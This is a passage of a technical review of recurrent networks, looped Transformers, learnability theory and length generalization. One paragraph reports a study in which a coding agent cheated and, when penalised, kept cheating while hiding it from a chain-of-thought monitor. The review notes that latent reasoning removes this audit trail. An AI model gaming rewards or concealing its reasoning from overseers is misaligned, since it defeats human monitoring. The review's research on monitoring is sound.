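The observers work much like the sparse teacher forcing of Mikhaeil and colleagues, which also uses data to correct the trajectory of a chaotic system.

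### Is it the best of both worlds?

In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train nonlinear recurrent language models with up to 7 billion weights. Gonzalez and colleagues call the models' performance very strong. DEER needs a d × d Jacobian for every step, which takes a lot of memory, so ParaRNN gives its Jacobians a simpler structure. It also limits the size of the weight matrices to keep the network contracting. Apple, where the group works, says the method combines the speed of linear networks with the expressive power of nonlinear ones.

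That is only partly true. A negative λ makes Newton's method fast, but it also makes the gradient fade. If every step shrinks all differences by at least some fixed factor, the effect of an early symbol eventually falls below the network's precision, so the network can't track parity over long inputs. The counters that solve path following don't shrink differences, so the method's guarantee doesn't cover them. But a network can be unstable in places and still have a negative λ overall. In one of Gonzalez and colleagues' tests, Newton's method needed few iterations on a system with two stable regions and an unstable one between them, so it may suit networks that switch between a few reliable memories.

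If the number of iterations stays fixed as the input gets longer, the procedure amounts to a fixed stack of linear scans with simple functions between them. By Merrill and colleagues' argument, that stack should remain in PNC1. The number of iterations therefore has to grow with input length for the procedure to compute something a linear network can't.

Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026) make this choice openly in *ParaTTT*. Their model's memory is a small neural network that takes a gradient step on every token it reads. If that network is linear, its update is the same as DeltaNet's. For a nonlinear network, they guess all the gradients, then refine the guesses with parallel passes. At 4,000 tokens, two refinements computed the memory's updates 32 times faster than an older approximation with the same error. A complete model with 340 million weights trained 4.9 times faster. Models with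 up to 1.3 billion weights matched or beat Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet that can also forget. But training uses an approximation and text generation uses the exact update, so the network that users run differs slightly from the one that was trained.

### Accepting the sequential steps

*M²RNN* (2026) keeps the nonlinear recurrence and runs it step by step, but makes each step better suited to graphics processors, which are fastest at multiplying matrices. A recurrent network whose state is a vector provides large matrices only if it processes many sequences together. M²RNN's state is a matrix, so it can use fast matrix multiplication even for a single sequence. In models that also contained attention layers, it outperformed Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet on language modelling, retrieval from the context and longer inputs. The largest model had 7 billion weights, of which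 it used 1 billion per token, and was trained on 100 billion tokens in sequences of about 4,000. Its sequential passes would take proportionally longer on longer sequences.

Large models now often mix attention with linear recurrent layers, and Merrill and colleagues mention Kimi, Qwen and Olmo Hybrid as examples. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) shows why the mixture can help, using a task that combines a parity count with looking up one bit of the input. At constant precision, attention alone needs a number of intermediate tokens that grows polynomially with the input length N. Gated DeltaNet alone fails if its state has far fewer than N bits, because the question comes after the data and could concern any bit. A hybrid solves the task in one pass by using the recurrent layer to count and two attention heads to find the bit.

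A fixed stack of attention and linear recurrent layers still can't solve problems outside PNC1 in one pass. It can do more if it writes intermediate tokens, or if a linear controller uses external memory, but then the steps have to run in sequence again.

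## Can repeating the same layers replace a longer written record?

A Transformer that writes out its steps gains computing time, but every step adds a token to its context. A looped Transformer, also called a recurrent-depth Transformer, instead sends its internal values through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the basic design as

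h₀ = P(x), then hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ) for r passes, then output = G(hᵣ)

Here x is the text in the window, and h holds a list of numbers for every token in it. P and G are optional ordinary layers at the start and end. F is a block of layers that uses the same weights on every pass. A block of 4 layers looped 32 times does as much computation as 128 layers but has only 4 layers of weights. Dehghani and colleagues started this line of work in 2018 with the Universal Transformer.

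### More time, but no more memory

If the number of passes r is fixed, a looped Transformer is an ordinary Transformer whose layers share weights. It therefore still solves only problems in TC0 when it answers without intermediate tokens. To solve problems outside TC0, it needs more passes on longer inputs.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, construct a one-layer looped Transformer that decides whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. Each pass through the layer joins pairs of known paths, which doubles the maximum path length, so paths of a thousand links take about ten passes. However, the network's width has to grow with the number of nodes.

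Looping alone can't make a network universal, because it adds no memory. If the window holds n tokens, each with d numbers of p bits, then the state h has ndp bits no matter how many times the layers repeat. The network is limited like a Turing machine whose tape can't grow beyond a fixed multiple of the input's length.

Giannou and colleagues showed in 2023 how to program a looped Transformer as a computer. Some positions in the input hold instructions, and others serve as memory. Each pass through the loop executes one instruction. In one version, the only instruction subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to another instruction if the result is zero or less. That single instruction is enough to run any program, but a program that uses more memory needs a longer input.

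Musat's design automatically adds one blank token to the context after every pass. Its weights have constant precision, but the intermediate values are exact fractions. The design is universal, but running it directly takes a lot of computation because every pass updates every token and compares it with all the others. Over a million passes, each attention head makes about 3 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, versus 5 × 10¹¹ for the step-by-step log.

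Le and colleagues describe a similar condition in a construction by Saunshi and colleagues, which reproduces m steps of a chain of thought in m passes. The construction also adds a wider hidden state, more attention heads and m token positions, so it still takes up the space that the written steps would have filled.

### Loops that explode and loops that do nothing

Training a loop of r passes is like training a recurrent network over r steps. The gradient runs back through r copies of the block, and the training program must store the values from each copy. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that ran a four-layer block an average of 32 times and represented each token with 5,280 numbers. For a text of 4,096 tokens, storing those numbers once after every looped layer, at 16 bits each, takes about 5.5 GB.

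The forward pass can go wrong too. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, split one pass into a linear part and the rest:

hₜ₊₁ = A · hₜ + B · e + R(hₜ, e)

Here e is the encoded input, which the loop reads again on every pass, and R contains the attention and feed-forward layers. If A multiplies some part of the state by more than 1 on every pass, that part can grow exponentially, as the gradient does in a recurrent network. In the paper's experiments, the learned A had a largest factor of 1 or more in the runs that diverged.

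Their design, Parcae, makes A diagonal and computes each entry as

a = exp(−Δ · exp(α))

where Δ is positive. Training can choose any α, and a still lies between 0 and 1. They tried five learning rates, the highest five times the lowest. An unprotected loop trained successfully only at the lowest, a loop with extra normalization at the two lowest, and Parcae at all five. The price is that the linear part now forgets. Anything the loop has to remember for many passes must survive through R, so the old conflict between stability and memory remains.

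*Loop-μP* (2026) deals with another source of growth. Layers with independent weights add changes that partly cancel, so their sum grows roughly as √N over N layers. A looped layer tends to add similar changes on every pass, so their sum can grow as N over N passes. Multiplying each change by 1/N corrects for this.

A loop can also be stable without being useful. In the first large run by Geiping and colleagues, the hidden states became the same for every token and the loss stopped improving. In the second run, the block learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, so 32 passes predicted text no better than one. The third run succeeded with normalization before and after each sublayer, a learned way of combining the state with the input, and a much lower learning rate.

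### Backpropagating through part of the loop

Geiping and colleagues backpropagate through only the last eight passes, however many the model makes. This cuts the 5.5 GB in the example to about 1.4 GB. As with any truncation, earlier passes get no direct correction. But all passes share the same weights, so updates computed from the last eight also change the earlier ones. Prairie and colleagues backpropagate through half the average number of passes.

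If the loop settles down, training can avoid unrolling it altogether. At a fixed point z\*, another pass changes nothing, so z\* = F(z\*, x, θ). Differentiating both sides gives

dz\*/dθ = J · dz\*/dθ + ∂F/∂θ

and therefore

dz\*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ

where J is the Jacobian of F at z\*. This is implicit differentiation, and deep equilibrium models, introduced in 2019, use it for training. The formula contains only the final state, so the memory needed doesn't depend on how many passes it took to get there.

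Solving a large system with I − J is still costly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, start from the series

(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + J³ + …

and keep only I. This one-step gradient treats everything before the last update as constant. Backpropagating through the last k passes at a fixed point keeps the first k terms.

The loop F(z) = wz + 1 shows how much this leaves out. Its fixed point is 1/(1 − w), and these are the derivatives with respect to w:

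| w | Exact | One-step | Last eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 3.98 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 100 | 773 |

The approximation is good only when the loop settles quickly. With a single number, dropping terms makes only the size of the gradient wrong, but in a real network it can also change the gradient's direction.

Even the exact formula describes only how the fixed point would move if the weights changed slightly. If the loop has settled on a wrong answer and the right one is a different fixed point, the gradient contains no information about how to reach it. A program that has halted is also at a fixed point, and the gradient there can't correct a wrong move made a thousand passes earlier.

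### Learning when to stop

A general-purpose loop has to run longer on some inputs than on others. Graves published a method for this in 2016, Adaptive Computation Time, which the Universal Transformer later adopted. The network produces a halting value after each pass and stops once the sum of these values reaches a threshold just below 1. If the values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the network stops after three passes and averages their results with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A "ponder cost" in the loss discourages unnecessary passes.

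Zhu and colleagues use a similar gate in Ouro, their family of looped language models. After pass t the gate gives a probability λₜ of stopping there, so the probability that the model stops at exactly pass t is

pₜ = λₜ · (1 − λₜ₋₁) · … · (1 − λ₁)

The last pass gets whatever probability remains. The training objective is

L = Σₜ pₜ · Lₜ − β · H(p)

where Lₜ is the prediction loss after pass t. H(p) is the entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly.

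Without the entropy term, the gate tends to reinforce its own early choices. A pass with a high pₜ gets more training, predicts better and so gets even more probability. Zhu and colleagues warn that all the probability can end up on the last pass. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) instead saw the gate learn to stop after the first pass, and the later passes no longer received a gradient. The overall loss still looked normal. With β at 0.15, raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training prevented this collapse. Without the gradual increase, the gate recovered within about 1,000 steps at the same β.

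A trained gate may not be essential. Zhu and colleagues also tried ending the loop once the hidden state had almost stopped changing. With two to three passes on average, this method scored within one or two percentage points of their best gate on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

### What looping adds to a language model

Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion weights on 795 billion tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it solved 34.8% with 32 passes through the repeated layers and none with one pass. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model solved 9.0% and a copy trained without looping solved 1.8%. But the copy used far less computation, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of extra computation.

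In a small experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained networks to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23 in one go, without writing intermediate results. On expressions with 24 operations, the longest in training, a network with 12 different layers got 34.8% right. One with three layers looped four times, which does the same amount of computation, got 92.2%. They attribute this to the looped network learning a repeated procedure once, while an ordinary one has to learn it again at each depth. Looping didn't help with storing facts, as both kinds of network memorised about two bits per weight.

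Marchenko and colleagues made a similar comparison at a larger scale. They trained a looped model and two ordinary ones on the same 310 billion tokens. With three passes, the looped model uses about as much computation per generated token as the larger ordinary one.

| Test | Ordinary, 1.4 billion weights | Looped, 1.4 billion, three passes | Ordinary, 3.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 69.1 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
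| DROP (reading) | 38.6 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.5 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 57.3 | 58.9 | 67.9 |

On maths and reading, looping gave most of the benefit of a model nearly three times larger, but it gave little of that benefit on common sense. The looped model has fewer weights, but training it with four passes took 1.4 times as much computation as training the larger ordinary model.

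More passes don't keep helping indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. They began with eight passes, but the loss became unstable, so they switched to four. Here is what happened when they varied the number of passes afterwards:

| Passes | MMLU, 1.4 billion weights | OlympiadBench, 2.6 billion | AIME 2024, 2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 68.6 | 52.0 |
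| 3 | 66.7 | 75.6 | 70.3 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 76.4 | 64.7 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 39.3 | 39.0 |

On the two maths competitions, OlympiadBench and AIME, the model lost much of its ability when it ran for eight passes instead of the four it was trained with. It seems to have learned a four-stage procedure rather than a rule it can apply for as long as a problem requires. The competition scores also come from a version trained to write out its reasoning, so there the loop supplements the written steps rather than replacing them.

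### Small networks that solve puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model of Wang and colleagues computes its answers in two looped modules, with 27 million weights in total, and writes no intermediate steps. The fast module updates several times while the slow one stays fixed, then the slow one updates once and gives the fast one a new starting point. This is meant to stop the loop from settling too early. After a round of these cycles, called a segment, the model gives an answer, and training updates the weights by comparing it with the correct one. The next segment starts from the resulting state, but no gradient flows back into the previous segment. A small extra output, trained by Q-learning, controls whether the model stops or continues.

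Wang and colleagues reported that their model scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. Wang and colleagues also claim near-perfect results on hard Sudoku from only 1,000 examples, but the experiments they describe as near-perfect used the full training set of 3.8 million puzzles.

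ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested the model on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to the summary *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that an ordinary Transformer of similar size did almost as well as the two-module hierarchy. Much of the gain came from the outer loop of repeated segments, especially during training. Most of the performance came from training on the solved example grids of the evaluation tasks themselves, and little carried over from other tasks.

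*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that this model also violates the fixed-point assumption behind the one-step gradient. The model has several fixed points, some of them wrong solutions, and tends to stay at the first one it reaches.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model drops the hierarchy and uses one network of about 7 million weights to repeatedly revise an answer and a separate hidden state. Training backpropagates through a full round of revision instead of relying on a fixed point. ARC Prize reports scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examine how much of the model's performance comes from recursion, and point to solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote as another source. Repeated revision helps small networks,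 but these scores are weak evidence of a general reasoning procedure.

### Hidden passes or written steps

A recorded chain of thought provides a training target for every step, and a Transformer can train on all the steps in parallel. Passes through a loop usually have no such targets and must run one after another even in training. However, training a loop doesn't require worked solutions, and Geiping and colleagues trained theirs on standard data.

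Le and colleagues describe two methods that give the passes more feedback. One trains successive passes to predict annotated reasoning steps. The other, RLTT, spreads the reward for a finished answer over all passes. With answers limited to 2,048 tokens, an Ouro model trained with RLTT scored 86.0% on a set of maths problems, compared with 71.6% when only the last pass received the reward.

Loops don't automatically save computation or memory. If the whole network loops, three extra passes on a token take about as much computation as writing three more tokens. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that standard software also stores separate keys and values for every pass, so the cache grows with the number of passes. Zhu and colleagues found that while generating text, Ouro could keep only the last pass's keys and values, a quarter of the total. Its GSM8K score stayed at 78.9% after rounding,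 and another maths score fell by two points. Keeping only the first pass's keys and values reduced the GSM8K score to 18.7%.

The hidden state can also hold more information than a written token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 bits for a state of 2,560 16-bit numbers. A trained network may use only a small part of that capacity.

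The main loss is that people can't read the hidden state. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) showed that a language model caught a coding agent cheating more reliably when it could read the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only the agent's actions. When training penalised suspicious reasoning too strongly, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing about it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that hidden reasoning removes this "most accessible audit trail" altogether.

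Zhu and colleagues argue that a looped model's hidden states are in one way a more faithful record of its reasoning than a written chain of thought, because the hidden states produce the answer. They gave Ouro pairs of questions, asked whether the two meant the same thing, and decoded its answer after each pass. The answers after the second and fourth passes agreed on only 36.1% of 1,000 pairs, which they take as a sign that the model was still computing its answer. In an ordinary model that writes out a chain of thought, a simple probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began.

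The test shows that later passes change the answer, but not why. On a yes-or-no question, two unrelated coin flips would agree half the time, so agreement of 36.1% suggests that one of the passes leans systematically towards yes or no. Decoding an answer also reveals much less than decoding the argument behind it would. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* cautions that such readouts show what information a state contains, not the mechanism that uses it. A written chain of thought may be incomplete or misleading, but a person can check it against the answer without first working out how to read it.

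## How much of the difficulty comes from the training examples?

Written steps let people check a model's work, and they also give training more information than a final answer does. Training on inputs and answers alone can fail because several programs may fit all the examples, or because gradient descent may not find the right program even when the examples determine it.

Suppose a learner has seen the bit-flipper's output for all 14 strings of one to three bits. A program that flips strings of up to three bits and copies longer ones fits these examples just as well. Every finite set of examples is also consistent with wrong programs like this one, so a learner can never be sure it has the right program. It might still settle on the right one eventually, and in 1967 Mark Gold studied when this is possible.

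### Learning in the limit

In Gold's setting, a learner receives pairs (x, f(x)) one at a time and outputs a program after each. An adversary chooses the order, but every input must eventually appear. The learner succeeds if it settles on one correct program after finitely many mistakes, and it doesn't need to detect when this has happened. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) starts from Gold's theorem that no single algorithm succeeds for every computable function.

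For any learner, the proof constructs a function that the learner cannot learn. At any point, the function could continue with 0 for all remaining inputs or with 1 for all of them. These continuations give different functions, so to learn both, the learner would have to settle on a different program for each, and at least one continuation must make it change its current guess. A mechanical procedure simulates the learner on both continuations until its guess changes, fixes the outputs up to that point and repeats from there. The resulting function is computable because the procedure is mechanical, but the learner keeps changing its guess forever.

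Papazov and colleagues infer in their 2026 interpreter paper that neither correct answers nor rewards for them can identify every computable function without a helpful curriculum. This is true but has little bearing on most of the algorithms people want networks to learn. Papazov and Flammarion prove that correct answers are enough to identify a function in the limit if the learner knows what kind of time limit the function obeys, such as polynomial time (P). The learner can then test programs in order of size, stop each test when the time runs out and keep the first program that fits. Without a time limit, it may wait forever for a program that never halts. Addition is in P, so Gold's theorem doesn't explain why Zaremba and Sutskever's controller failed to learn long addition from rewards.

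Even a rough measurement of how long each answer took removes Gold's barrier for all computable functions. A robot that typed inputs into a terminal and timed the replies would have enough information.

Having enough information doesn't make the search practical. A Turing machine with five states and three symbols has 15 rules, each with 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 options, so there are 45¹⁵, or about 6 × 10²⁴, possible rule tables. With ten states, there are about 4 × 10⁵⁸.

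### What a record of steps adds

Papazov and Flammarion also study policy-trajectory observations, the kind of data Papazov and colleagues later used to train their controller. These record what an expert machine read, what it wrote and how it moved at each step, but not its internal state. For the bit-flipper, one entry would be "read 0, write 1, move right".

Because the tape is outside the controller, the learner only has to find a finite automaton that turns the sequence of symbols read into the sequence of actions. It can test any candidate by replaying the record, and the test always ends when the record does. Papazov and Flammarion prove that a learner trying automata this way eventually gets every computable function right. They assume that the learner knows the expert is a Turing machine and knows its alphabet, that the records contain no errors, and that every relevant input eventually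 appears.

The theorem sets no limit on how much data this takes, and a further theorem shows that no computable limit exists. For example, two machines can each run the same program P for as many steps as the input has symbols. The first answers 1 if P halts in that time and 0 otherwise, while the second always answers 0. Their records are identical on every input too short for P to finish. Any method for calculating from the rule tables how much data is enough to tell them apart would also determine whether P ever halts, which Turing proved no general procedure can do. Therefore, no polynomial in the size of the machine can bound the amount of data, even for machines that run in linear time.

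This result is about the total length of the records. In the example, one record is enough if it is long enough, and Papazov and Flammarion leave open whether a polynomial number of records always suffices.

The choice of expert matters too. For every computable function defined on all inputs, there is provably a Turing machine that computes it in a way a fairly simple algorithm can learn from polynomially many records. That machine may use extra tape symbols, presumably to write down what it would otherwise keep in its hidden state.

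### Being right most of the time

All these theorems require the learner to be right on every relevant input. A learner that may occasionally be wrong needs far less data. If there are N possible rule tables, a standard bound says that

m = ln(N/δ) / ε

random examples are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every table that fits all m examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source. For the 6 × 10²⁴ tables above, with ε and δ both at 1%, m is about 6,200. The two timer machines no longer cause trouble. If the inputs that separate them are common, the learner soon sees one, and if they are rare, confusing the machines costs little.

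Wei and colleagues proved that a Transformer doesn't necessarily need many more examples than a small rule table, even though it has many more possible settings. For machines that give a yes-or-no answer within T steps, the number of examples their Transformer needs is polynomial in the number of states, the number of symbols and log T. For T = 1,000,000, log₂ T is only about 20. They estimate that earlier constructions would need a number of examples at least proportional to T.

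This improvement comes from making the network insensitive to small changes in its weights. Like Merrill and Sabharwal's Transformer, the network has to find the last record made on a given tape cell. It writes positions in binary and finds the record by a binary search through about log T layers, instead of relying on tiny differences between attention scores. Extra layers round the intermediate values back to 0 or 1.

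Wei and colleagues use a fairly ordinary architecture but idealise the training. They assume that training finds the exact minimum of a special loss function, which they describe as computationally intractable to optimise. The network feeds its output vector back into itself for T steps, so gradient descent would have to backpropagate through a very long run. The theorem therefore shows that the data are sufficient, but not whether gradient descent could learn from them.

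### A subset that the gradient can't see

Parity is the clearest case in which a few examples determine the answer but gradient descent doesn't find it. Someone secretly chooses a subset S of the positions in an n-bit string. Each example is a random string x with a label y, which is 1 if the bits at those positions contain an even number of 1s and −1 otherwise. If S consists of the first and third positions, the string 1011 has the label 1, because both of those bits are 1. The parity task in earlier sections used every bit, but here the learner has to work out which positions are in S.

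Any wrong subset gives the wrong label on exactly half of all strings, so it matches the labels of m random examples with probability 2^(−m). For n = 30, forty random examples rule out every wrong subset with probability above 99.9%. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, can then find S quickly using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

For a network with output p and squared loss ½(p − y)², the gradient averaged over all strings is

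∇L = E[p · ∇p] − E[y · ∇p]

where E means the average. Only the last term depends on S, and it measures how strongly the network's derivatives correlate with the label. The labels for different subsets are uncorrelated with each other, so one derivative can't correlate strongly with many of them. Its squared correlations with all 2ⁿ possible labels add up to at most its own average square. If G² is the average squared length of ∇p, then for a random subset

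average of |E[y · ∇p]|² ≤ G² / 2ⁿ

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proved this bound for squared loss and for a common family of classification losses. The bound holds for any network at any fixed weights, provided the inputs and the subset are uniformly random.

For n = 30, the squared variation is at most about 10⁻⁹ of G², so the gradient typically changes by no more than about G/33,000 from one subset to another. Averaging the gradient over b examples leaves a random error of roughly G/√b, so detecting the difference would take about 2³⁰ (about a billion) examples, whereas forty are enough for Gaussian elimination.

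Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to learn parities over n-bit inputs. It had one hidden layer of 10n neurons, more than enough to represent every parity. At around n = 30, it did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training. Universality can't be the cause, because the network isn't universal and its gradient doesn't have to pass through a long chain of steps.

The task is much easier if S is known to be small. For n = 30 there are only 4,060 subsets of three bits, and the bound becomes G²/4,060.

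A faint signal alone doesn't prove that training must fail. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the subset from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that training fails if each step uses the gradient averaged over all inputs and adds a little noise. The theorem covers networks of polynomial size, fewer than 2^(n/10) steps and noise variance of at least 2^(−n/10), for large enough n. At n = 30 it would cover fewer than eight steps, but at n = 300 about a billion.

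### Labelling the partial results

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each input was a set of small pictures of a sloping line. The label was the parity of the directions in which the lines sloped. Training with only this label worked for one or two pictures but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. With an additional label for the slope in each picture, training needed at most 2,500 steps for up to four pictures.

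Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that partial results help in the same way when the subset is hidden. Suppose the hidden subset S contains 16 of 32 bits. The training sequence shows the 32 bits, then the parities of eight pairs from S, the parities of four pairs of those results, the parities of two pairs of the next results, and finally the answer. Each of these 15 labels depends on only two earlier entries.

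This makes the gradient far more informative. There are about 601 million ways to choose 16 bits from 32, but only 496 ways to choose the first pair, so the bound on the gradient's typical variation rises from G/24,500 to G/22.

The theorem requires a simple recurrent network to be wide enough, but polynomial width suffices. Training changes only the recurrent weights and leaves the others at their random starting values. It uses teacher forcing, so the network sees the correct earlier results while it learns each new one. Gradient descent, taking one example at a time, then reaches any desired accuracy in a polynomial number of updates. Each result must be a simple function of a small, fixed number of earlier entries, because the number of updates grows exponentially with the number of entries.

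At test time the network has to use its own partial results. Wies and colleagues show that its chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of its error rates on each step. If the error rate is 0.1% on each of 15 steps, the chance of a wrong final answer is at most 1.5%.

The result extends to every function in P if its computation is broken into small steps and the training examples include the partial result of each step. For some of these functions, standard assumptions in cryptography imply that no polynomial-time learner can do noticeably better than guessing without the partial results. Parity isn't one of them, since Gaussian elimination can learn it from the answers alone.

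According to Papazov and Flammarion, Eran Malach showed in 2024 that even a linear model that predicts one token at a time can learn any computable function on binary inputs of a fixed length, if it trains on suitable chains of thought. "Learn" here means reaching a low error rate with high probability.

In these theorems, whoever writes the records does much of the work. To write down the parity of the first pair, the teacher must already know two members of S. Step records are therefore most useful when someone has a working program or an expert to copy, and they don't help discover an algorithm that nobody knows. They also don't guarantee success on longer inputs. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Zichao Wei, 2026) makes this point by citing a theorem by Kraus and colleagues on Transformers with a chain of thought.

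### Networks built so that gradient descent can run a learner

Despite the parity results, gradient descent can do nearly as well as any efficient learning algorithm if someone can design the network and its starting weights. Abbe and Sandon proved that if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a class of functions from random examples, one can build a polynomial-size network that learns the class almost as accurately by gradient descent. The starting weights don't depend on which function in the class is the target.

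This doesn't contradict the negative theorem, because the network trains on one example at a time. The gradient from a single example doesn't shrink as n grows, and it can encode the example's label and every bit of its input. Averaging the gradient over every possible input cancels almost all of this information.

Abbe and Sandon use the network's weights as a computer's memory. Some parts of the network perform the learner's calculations and are designed to stay unchanged during updates. Other parts control the derivatives so that each update writes the intended values into particular weights. A correct prediction produces no update, so the network would otherwise store only the examples it got wrong. Abbe and Sandon add random bits to the input to prevent this bias.

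The construction is contrived. To learn parity, the designer builds a parity-learning algorithm into the starting weights, and gradient descent only updates its memory. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of the conference version, *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), a network with size proportional to n² and depth proportional to log n can do this. One of the NeurIPS reviewers doubted that we can learn anything about networks used in practice from such a complex structure. Abbe and Sandon argue more modestly, and it seems correctly, that any proof that deep learning can't learn something has to restrict the starting weights, the noise or the way gradients are computed.

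Training on one example at a time turns out not to be essential. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, considered gradients whose entries lie between −1 and 1 and are rounded to multiples of ρ. A suitably built network can still emulate any learner if the number of examples per update, b, satisfies

b · ρ < 1/8

This allows 127 examples per update when ρ = 2⁻¹⁰ and about two million when ρ = 2⁻²⁴. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², gradient descent can do no more than a method that uses only approximate averages over the data, and no such method can efficiently learn parity.

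*Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) describes a network whose starting weights don't have the learning algorithm built in. The network first stores the training examples in a memory layer, using one gradient update per example. It then repeatedly applies the same small filter to every 3 × 3 patch of a grid. With the right weights, the filter simulates a Turing machine that reads the stored examples, learns from them and classifies a new input.

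The filter's size depends only on the number of states, s, in that Turing machine, even though the whole network may have trillions of neurons. If training picks the filter's weights at random from a suitable finite set, it hits on a combination that does at least as well as the machine with a probability of at least

s^(−c·s²)

for some constant c. Training restarts with new random weights many times and keeps the network that does best on separate test examples. For a fixed s, the number of restarts doesn't grow with the amount of data, so the total time is polynomial.

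Even if c were only 1, a machine with five states could need about 3 × 10¹⁷ restarts, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are too large to be meaningful in practice. The filter's learning rate is zero, so gradient descent stores the examples but does not help find the program. The random restarts find it, much like the learner that tests one program after another until one fits.

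## Do Transformers that learn to write out their steps keep working on longer problems?

Written-out steps help training, but every training set has a longest example. A Transformer trained on short examples may learn a procedure that fails on longer ones, even though theorists have proved that suitable weights exist. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment on addition with models of 50 million to 3 billion weights. After training on 15-digit numbers, none of them could add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit numbers did carry over to 60 digits, and adding more data beyond a certain amount made little difference.

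### A programming language made of counts

Theorists predict which tasks will carry over to longer inputs with a small programming language called C-RASP (Counting RASP). At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can check the current symbol, count how many positions so far meet some condition, and compare sums of these counts. It can combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". Yang and colleagues give a program for balanced brackets nested at most four deep. With a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, it checks two conditions:

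- At every position, the number of a's minus the number of b's is between 0 and 4.
- At the last position, the two numbers are equal.

For aabb the difference runs 1, 2, 1, 0, so the program accepts it. For abba it runs 1, 0, −1, 0, so the program rejects it.

Transformers are well suited to counting because an attention head that weights all earlier tokens equally computes the fraction of them that meet a condition. Two fractions computed at the same position have the same denominator, so comparing them also compares the counts. C-RASP has no instruction for fetching the symbol at an arbitrary position.

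Huang and colleagues connected C-RASP to training in 2025 using an idealized learner. For each training length n, the learner is given every example up to that length and picks a Transformer that fits them all, with a preference for simple ones. The candidates may use only the distance between two positions, and distance must stop mattering beyond some limit. A task generalizes if, from some n onwards, the chosen Transformer is also right on longer test inputs. The learner succeeds on every task that has a C-RASP program. Its predictions have held up fairly well in experiments, even though it isn't gradient descent. Transformers tend to generalize on tasks with a C-RASP program and fail to on others.

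A chain of thought can turn a hard task into one that needs only counts. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) shows this for parity, using E for even and O for odd. The obvious chain gives the running parity after each bit, so for 0010100 it is E E O O E E E. To write the fifth letter, the model has to find the fifth bit. The paper's alternative for the same input is E O E. The model starts with E and alternates until it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input, and the last letter is the answer.

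### Why the steps stay within TC0

Kraus and colleagues prove that, with a finite alphabet, the only yes-or-no questions a C-RASP program can answer by writing a chain of thought are those in TC0, however long the chain gets. The proof covers Transformers with no position encoding or with absolute positions, and they expect the same result for RoPE and ALiBi, two encodings common in language models.

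In the proof, Alice has the input and Bob has to write the chain of thought. The program uses the input only through counts, so Alice can send Bob the values of those counts at the last few positions. If there are 20 counts, each at most n, she has at most (n + 1)²⁰ possible messages, which is polynomial in n. A TC0 circuit can compute the counts and then look up the final answer in a table with one entry per message.

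The table contains only Bob's answers, so Bob can compute for as long as he needs to. The chain is limited by how little information it can get about the order of the input, which is also why Jiang and colleagues' purely counting Transformer couldn't recognise palindromes.

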